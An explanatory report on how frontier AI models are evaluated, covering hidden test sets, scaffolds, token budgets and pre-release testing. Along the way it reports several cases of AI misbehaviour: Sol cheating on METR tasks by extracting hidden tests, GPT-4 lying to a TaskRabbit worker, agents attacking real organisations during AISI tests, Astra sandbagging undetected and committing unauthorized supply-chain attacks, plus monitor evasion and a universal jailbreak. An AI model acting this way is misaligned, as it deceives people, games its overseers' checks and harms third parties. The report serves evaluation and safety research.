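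Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators replace hidden tasks regularly, generate new ones automatically, or limit how often models see them. They cite an early case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten old problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones.

Writing new tasks by hand takes a lot of work, so new sets are often small. An ARC-AGI-3 environment needs a designer and ten human testers, and a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours just to solve. The second batch of First Proof, a test made of previously unseen mathematics problems, had ten problems, and the best model solved six (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). In a set that small, one lucky answer would change the score by 10 percentage points.

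New tasks also make it harder to compare models over time. If this year's model scores higher on the new tasks than last year's model did on the old ones, the new tasks may just be easier. The evaluator can run the old model on the new tasks, but only if the developer still offers that model.

Generated tasks cost much less. A program takes a template and changes the numbers, names or files, so each model gets a version no model has seen. The evaluator still has to build the generator and make sure every version is solvable, since one fault in the template may affect them all. A developer can also train on the template's general pattern, much as the foundation suspects developers did with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

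Evaluators can avoid secrecy by using problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI runs a test based on open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The questions are public, but there were no solutions to leak when the test began. Each attempt has a budget of $300 and 72 hours, so testing one model on 100 problems could cost up to $30,000. People or models have since solved 17 of the problems, which makes those problems less useful because a model trained after the solutions came out could remember them. Few other fields have suitable problems, because an evaluator needs a way to recognize a correct solution that nobody has seen.

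Secure hardware could keep tasks secret even from the developer whose model attempts them, while keeping the model's weights secret from the evaluator. Some processors can encrypt a running program's memory so that the machine's owner can't read it, and can issue a signed record of which program is running. The developer would load its encrypted weights and the evaluator its encrypted tasks. Each would check the record, then release its decryption key to the program.

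Both sides would have to trust the maker of the processor and inspect the program carefully, because a hidden instruction could copy the tasks out. The developer would also have to adapt the software that runs its model, and failed runs would be harder to investigate. An agent that searches the web would send parts of its task out of the sealed system. The hardware also would not prevent a developer from training on similar tasks.

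### Faults that outsiders can't find

Epoch AI originally estimated that 7 percent of FrontierMath's problems were faulty, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, more than a year after the benchmark's launch, a notice on Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked these, Epoch released a second version in June. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the benchmark, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The models' rankings stayed similar but all their scores rose, as *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports, so the earlier scores had been too low.

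Before the review, Epoch had found some faults by studying individual answers. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, it discovered two problems on which it had wrongly denied models credit. Outsiders could do very little of this checking because they could see only a few sample problems. One reader noticed that a formula in the first public sample made no sense, and the mathematician who wrote the problem agrees in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Apparently nobody had reported the error earlier, even though the problem was public.

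Outsiders found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI, which didn't create the benchmark, could read every public task before it reported that about 30 percent were broken. Other outsiders discovered the leaked answers and built repaired versions.

The 30 and 42 percent figures don't show which benchmark was worse, because OpenAI counted tasks that its reviewers considered broken, while Epoch counted every problem that it corrected or removed. Publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that its flaws will be found quickly, since SWE-bench Verified was public for more than a year before OpenAI released its audit.

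Once somebody reports a fault in a public task, anyone can check the claim and recalculate the scores, but with FrontierMath, readers have to trust Epoch about which problems were wrong and whether the new answers are right. Epoch deserves some trust because it published an embarrassing result about its own work. It could earn more by releasing problems once they are too easy to be useful, but it would need OpenAI's permission.

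### Small hidden sets

Hidden sets are often small, because each task is expensive and evaluators don't want to expose more tasks than they have to. If a model solves half of the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems, the standard error of its score is about 11 points, so its long-run success rate on similar problems could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent.

Even a stable score can hide a lot of luck. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 Tier 4 problems, and it solved six each time. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it solved eight different problems across the two runs, so only four were solved both times. Repeating a test averages out this kind of luck, but it doesn't help if the few hidden tasks happen to suit a particular model. With a closed model, each extra run also sends the tasks to the developer again. The ARC Prize Foundation uses a single run.

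### Models that recognize a test

A model may recognize that it is being tested even if it has never seen the task. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Artificial tasks often have telltale details, such as an invented company with only three files and a password left in plain view. Models see many examples of this style in training, from published environments. Gui's coding tasks were private, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still wrote that one of them looked like a benchmark.

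Apollo Research, an AI safety organization with early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

The lower count may mean that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse at recognizing tests, which would make it less likely to behave well just because it is being tested. But OpenAI warns in its system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, that the model may recognize tests as often as before and have learned not to mention it. It is also possible that the model writes less about its circumstances in general, which would lower the count even if its awareness hadn't changed.

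Transformer finds some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheats. METR caught it breaking rules or exploiting loopholes more often than any other public model it had evaluated, and a model trying to impress its testers would probably have been more careful. This is weak evidence that the model wasn't trying to impress them, because a model might hide other kinds of behavior without hiding cheating on a coding task.

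Counting mentions can't settle the question, because a model can detect something without mentioning it. A more informative test would present the same situation in an obviously artificial form and in a realistic one, then compare the model's behavior. In the small replication, o3 went back to cheating when the request sounded like a colleague's message. This is weak evidence of such a difference, since the new wording may have mattered for other reasons.

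Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for tests of behavior than for tests of ability. An agent that can't repair a login system won't gain the skill by realizing that the repair is a test. But an agent that would otherwise lie or ignore a restriction may behave better when it believes it is being tested. The result then shows that the agent can identify the behavior its testers want, but not how it will act with a customer.

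A model that recognizes a test of ability could fail it on purpose, for instance to appear less capable of hacking than it is. A low score on a dangerous skill is therefore less reassuring if the model may have recognized the test. A high score is harder to fake in this way, although an agent can still get one by cheating.

OpenAI has tried to make tests more realistic with a method called deployment simulation, which takes real conversations that users had with an older model and has the new model respond instead. These conversations weren't written as tests, so they should give the new model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI also looked at real coding tasks from its own employees and found that in about 0.25 percent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to.

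At that rate, a hidden set of 100 tasks would contain no such case about 78 percent of the time, even if the model behaved as it does in real use. To measure rare behavior, an evaluator therefore needs a lot of realistic material. Developers collect this material from their users every day, but outside evaluators can use it only if a developer gives them access.

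## How tools, scaffolds and budgets change the result

An agent can attempt every task honestly and still score far below its ability if the scaffold discards information the model needs or the budget runs out too early. A score therefore reflects the combination of model, scaffold and budget.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes it as modifying the scaffold until the agent has its best chance on the tasks. Even the wording of a prompt can matter. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on competition mathematics using a prompt from Z.ai with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

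### The same model on two scaffolds

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with one scaffold and 99.9 percent with another.

The two scaffolds differ in what they keep between requests to the model. A game can take hundreds of actions, and the scaffold has to request each one. The Standard scaffold keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary (compaction).

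| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

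With the Provider Adapter's better memory, Astra scored 34 points higher at the lowest reasoning setting than it did at the highest setting without the adapter. Using the adapter was also cheaper at every setting, presumably because the model didn't have to work out each game repeatedly.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its staff read some of Sol's attempts and noticed that the official scaffold deleted the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI wants its models to score well, and a high score on the public games means little by itself. But familiarity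 with the games doesn't easily explain the difference, because Sol played the same ones both times, and the foundation's own test of Astra on hidden games had a similar result.

The foundation now publishes both kinds of score. It uses the Standard scaffold to compare models from different companies under identical, minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to test models in a setup closer to what customers get. OpenAI uses the same memory features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

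Comparing scores from different scaffolds misleads readers. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake when it compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7 percent with that scaffold, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

Tools also change the result. On another scaffold, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, fight and predict the guards' patrols. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

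### Caps on turns, time, money and tokens

A cap on turns limits how many times the scaffold calls the model, regardless of how much the model does in each turn. It therefore favors an agent that puts five commands into one turn over an agent that runs them one by one. CAISI sets a cap of 300 messages per task on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine.

When an evaluation caps wall-clock time, the result also depends on the speed of the servers. An agent could fail only because the servers were busy, or lose an hour while a large program compiles.

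A spending cap makes the result depend on the developer's prices. For example, FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI's test of unsolved mathematics problems, allows $300 per attempt. OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for Astra, so Epoch's software calculated its costs at Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, recalculated every cost and stopped counting one of Astra's successes because it had cost $405. This can't fully correct the run, because Astra could check its remaining budget with a tool that relied on the wrong prices. When Astra had actually spent $300, the tool still showed about $140 left. With the right figure, Astra might have paced its work differently.

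Tokens are a more direct measure of how much text a model has processed, but evaluators count them in different ways. A scaffold normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so the model may receive the same file a hundred times. Developers charge much less for this repeated text. At the prices that CAISI lists for GPT-5.4 mini, new input costs about 17 percent as much as output, and repeated input about 2 percent.

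CAISI's own unit, the weighted token, has a similar pattern:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 400,000 tokens of distinct text, but receives 20 million tokens of input in total because text is repeated. It has used 100,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 592,000 weighted tokens. CAISI allows 1 million on PortBench and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified, so this agent could finish on the first benchmark but would run out on the second. AISI counts every token equally and would record 20.1 million for the same run. CAISI's cap of 1 million weighted tokens may therefore allow much more work than AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million, even though the number is smaller.

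CAISI used the same caps for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It notes that its own SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because the prompt, scaffold and budget differ.

### What a larger token budget buys

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much evaluators miss by stopping early. The researchers, most of them at AISI, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger budgets than usual. They converted existing caps into tokens to compare them. A cap of 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro came to about 16 million tokens, and a cap of 3.3 hours on Terminal-Bench came to about 7.3 million.

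| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical questions, no tools) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

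The gains on the two coding benchmarks look tiny because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the top of the usual range. Evaluators who start lower have more to gain, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25 percent. The FrontierMath figure is less certain, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

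Larger budgets also substantially improve results in hacking tests. AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private challenges with much higher token limits. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustrative example, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That is a little over 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take almost another 50 million tokens.

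A run with the 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker with a valuable target could easily afford that, but an evaluator has to pay for several runs of each of many tasks, and the bill grows quickly as tasks get longer. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's.

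A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which also distorts time horizons. AISI calculates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the leading models, that length was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is shaky because AISI had probably not tested any tasks that long. When it published its trend in May 2026, its longest task took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more.

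AISI knows that its cap of 2.5 million tokens makes models look weaker. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI keeps the cap to compare new models with old ones, and because the newest models solve nearly every task without it, which makes a time horizon impossible to calculate. But the cap also hides some of the progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

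*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that in every generation of models it examined, scores leveled off as the models used more tokens. Models trained with more computing power also scored higher at any given token budget, so an evaluator can't make an old model match a new one by letting it run longer.

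### Repeated attempts

For an agent that solves a task with probability *p* in each independent attempt, pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent that succeeds in 5 percent of independent attempts has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A 5 percent score on breaking into a network may therefore not be reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. But the company may notice a failed attempt and block further ones.

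The formula applies to a single task. It gives answers that are too high when used with a benchmark's average score, because some tasks are easy for a model and others are beyond it. For example, GPT-5 Pro scored 12.5 percent on each of two runs of FrontierMath Tier 4, so the formula predicts that it would solve 23 percent of the problems at least once. The actual figure, reported by Epoch AI, was 17 percent because many of the successes were on the same problems.

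FrontierMath Erdős tests an agent on 68 of Paul Erdős's unsolved problems. Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a public catalog of Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. The agent has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers but has no internet access.

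In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to the scaffold. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each success |
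|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

The $300 cap affected the result, since every success on the last three problems cost more than that. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run, and about 7 percent of them succeeded. Astra made 172 attempts on 56 other problems and solved none of them. If every problem had been equally hard, three attempts at each would have solved about 13 of the 68. Astra solved five, including two that it solved on every attempt.

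Evaluators also have to decide whether to spend a budget on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 65.7 to 72.0 percent on Terminal-Bench, but added only about 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs, apparently because they could make better use of a long one.

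Evaluators also choose whether to tell the agent that an answer is wrong and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, but less realistic for a scientist with an open question, because nobody can tell the agent whether its answer is right.

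### What ten runs can establish

AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, to test whether an agent can carry out a long operation. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few to show that its true success rate is close to 30 percent. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range of true rates that fit a result, runs from about 11 to 60 percent. AISI would need about 80 runs to narrow this to roughly 10 points either side of the estimate.

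In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had supplied since the earlier test, finished 6 of 10 runs. Because the versions differ, this result doesn't replace the earlier one. It is also weak evidence that the newer version is better. Its confidence interval is about 31 to 83 percent, which overlaps heavily with the interval for the earlier result. If both versions were equally good and finished nine runs between them, the newer one would finish at least three more than the older one about 18 percent of the time by chance.

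AISI has better evidence that the newer version had improved. The earlier version couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that includes industrial equipment, while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 runs. Counting completed steps can also help, because it includes progress made in failed runs. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

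A result of zero is just as uncertain. An agent with a true success rate of 25 percent has about a 6 percent chance (0.75¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row, so an evaluator who sees ten failures can't confidently rule out that rate. At that rate, an attacker with ten attempts would have a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The token budget adds to this uncertainty. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 20 million, Mythos Preview would have scored 0 in 10, and extra runs at that limit would not have revealed the mistake. The April version was still making progress when its runs ended at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version's curve flattened before the cap, so more tokens would probably have changed its result less.

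AISI's simulated networks are also easier than many real ones, because they have no active defenders and an agent isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. A high score may therefore overestimate what a model could do to a well-defended company, though a model with a low score might do better with more tokens.

### One setting or many

When a test is public, outsiders can keep trying new scaffolds and budgets for months. OpenAI could rerun the public ARC-AGI-3 games because it had the games and the official scaffold. In an open competition described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), Tufa Labs took first place with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. Epoch published the Erdős problems and all the software, so anyone can spend more than $300 attempting them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI solved many of them in October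 2026, in a single release of over 700 proofs.

A private test before release usually has one scaffold, one budget and a deadline. If the agent fails, outsiders can't find out whether a better memory or another 50 million tokens would have been enough. The result is best read as a lower bound on the model's ability, which may be considerably higher.

The minimum success rate that an evaluation supports may be lower than the published score. If an agent succeeds in three of ten runs, its score is 30 percent, but the result only supports a true rate of at least about 11 percent. Runs in which the agent came across the answer instead of working it out, or gamed the grader, don't demonstrate the ability and shouldn't count as successes.

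A private evaluator can test at several budgets to learn how far an agent's measured score is below the best it could achieve. If the score stops rising well before the cap, more tokens on the same scaffold probably won't help, although a better scaffold still might. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Private evaluators can also use public findings. About five weeks after OpenAI described its two memory settings on the public games, the ARC Prize Foundation reported results on its hidden games with both settings turned on.

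## How a private pre-deployment evaluation is run

When outsiders test an unreleased model, its developer decides which versions they get, for how long and with which safeguards. These terms limited an early test of this kind in 2023.

### The 2023 test of GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. (ARC is unrelated to the ARC Prize Foundation.) ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines and acquire resources without human help.

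According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC put the model in a simple loop in which it could run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. This program ran on a cloud server with a small amount of money and an account with a language model service. ARC investigated whether the program could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. Smaller tasks included sending a phishing message to a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding traces of its activity.

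In the best-known task, GPT-4 needed somebody to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. It contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker half-jokingly asked whether it was a robot. When ARC prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

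This story overstates GPT-4's independence. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that ARC's full technical report describes "heavy human scaffolding", and that GPT-4 often made things up or lost track of complex plans. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources.

ARC never had access to the final version of GPT-4, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. Weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions. ARC also couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks in question), as someone determined to misuse it might. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the final version and fine-tune it before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

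GPT-4's failure no longer reflects what agents can do, since some can now take over a simulated company network. But evaluators still have to negotiate for access to the final version of a model.

### Agreeing on access

A private evaluation starts with an agreement about access, confidentiality and publication. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement that also gave OpenAI a right to review the published report. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but developers provide access and tokens.

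The US government has its own agreements. According to the news site MeriTalk, CAISI announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. Agreements in May 2026 added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover tests before release, further assessments afterwards and joint research. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security, gives feedback. CAISI says the agreements support voluntary product improvements, and its announcement doesn't mention any power to delay a release.

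The agreements don't guarantee that the public will see any results. By November 2026 the center, now called CAISSI, had stopped releasing its regular safety assessments and had no permanent head, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. It may still be testing models, because it has continued to publish other work. In October, for example, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the center. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

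Evaluators usually want three kinds of access:

- The final model, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before its release.
- A version with fewer safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack a network looks the same as one that can't.
- The model's raw written reasoning, which can show whether an agent broke a rule by mistake or on purpose.

An evaluator may get the final model without the final safeguards. In April 2026, AISI tested the safeguards that OpenAI had built around GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past them for any request. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified serious jailbreak for cyberattacks. AISI couldn't confirm this because it was unable to properly test that configuration, according to Transformer's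 *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

### Running dangerous tests safely

An agent that can hack and has had its safeguards removed may attack something outside the test. This happened in 2026 during a routine AISI comparison of two simulated networks. AISI disclosed in an incident report that, over 122 runs with seven models, some agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations.

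AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. According to OpenAI, AISI considers this a possible cause of the unsanctioned actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of those actions. In October, AISI announced changes to its security and acknowledged that more work remained.

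The same month, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that the agencies advise evaluators to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. An evaluator should discard each machine after one test, let agents contact only approved addresses through a monitored gateway, and have a way to stop the agents quickly.

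These restrictions make a test less realistic, as they do when evaluators use them to stop agents from looking up answers. An evaluator can recover some realism by copying useful tools and websites into the test network, but this takes work and the copy will always be incomplete.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before the model's public release. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the raw reasoning. It also provided a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold and updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire about risk.

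METR ran Sol on its time horizon suite of 228 software tasks, then looked for cheating. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the environment or used a strategy that the task didn't allow. METR detected a higher rate of cheating for Sol than for any other public model it had tested on the same type of scaffold.

Some of Sol's cheating exposed hidden material. In one task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Keeping the tests secret didn't protect them, because Sol could reach them from inside the environment.

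Sol's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, depended on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

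The way METR counts cheating can change an agent's estimated time horizon. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 12 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent (four out of six) if METR excludes the runs with cheating, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is probably less than 12 hours under the first rule and probably more under the other two, though METR would need longer tasks to estimate how much more.

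Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, The Decoder notes in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which made the estimate very uncertain. The upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates Sol, since it may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits Sol with software skills when it may only have shown that it could find a flaw in the test. Leaving the runs out skews the result if Sol cheated mainly on the tasks it found hardest. METR said it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

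METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, includes a Critical threshold for models that can improve AI themselves. METR concluded that Sol didn't reach this threshold and couldn't fully automate AI research, because scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

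The conclusion is reasonable, because a model that could do all the work of AI researchers would probably stand out on many benchmarks, not just METR's. But the evidence was less independent than the evaluation as a whole. Some of it came from OpenAI, and relying on the trend means assuming that the next model will improve by roughly the usual amount, which the test is partly meant to check. A rough estimate is enough while models are far below a threshold, but for a model close to it, estimates of 11 and 270 hours could lead to opposite decisions.

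### What testers can learn before release

Anyone can test a model after its release, but usually only with its safeguards on and without seeing its full reasoning. By then, people are already using it. Evaluators with early access can measure what the model can do without safeguards while the developer can still improve the safeguards or delay the launch.

Such tests matter most for a model like GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classifies it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

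Before the release, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organizations to test Astra's capabilities. AISI found that in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which compromise a target through software or services it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The company Irregular reported a sharp increase in hacking ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which the model found a flaw in part of a common browser and built a working exploit for it, although Irregular had turned off one of the browser's protections.

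AISI's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, but this may be because they tested different kinds of tasks. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol. Ordinary coding tasks like these rarely give an agent a reason to attack anything, whereas AISI's test was about hacking.

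AISI published its finding on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. The public therefore didn't know the result at launch, though OpenAI may have.

Access to a model's reasoning may become less useful over time. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI found this mainly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so the result doesn't show that Astra does it unprompted. But if a future model did so unprompted, an evaluator reading its reasoning might mistake a deliberate failure for a lack of ability.

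### From single models to whole companies

Developers use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and tests timed for a release can miss this use. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. During that time, an agent could have written code for Anthropic or misused its access to the company's systems.

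In late 2025, METR (2025) announced that it would begin assessing each company periodically as a whole. The first result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and unpublished information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its unpublished information could appear in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, but any of them could leave partway through without an announcement.

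METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided this question into whether agents had the means to do it, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

METR assessed the means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. It also asked the companies how they used agents. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

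To assess whether agents might misbehave, METR collected incidents from public reports, AI companies and its own tests. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behavior. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond their instructions in order to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

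To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have detected the attempt almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes and plans. A model that reasons in writing leaves such notes, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Testing the model alone couldn't have produced this result, because it depends on Anthropic's systems as much as on the agent.

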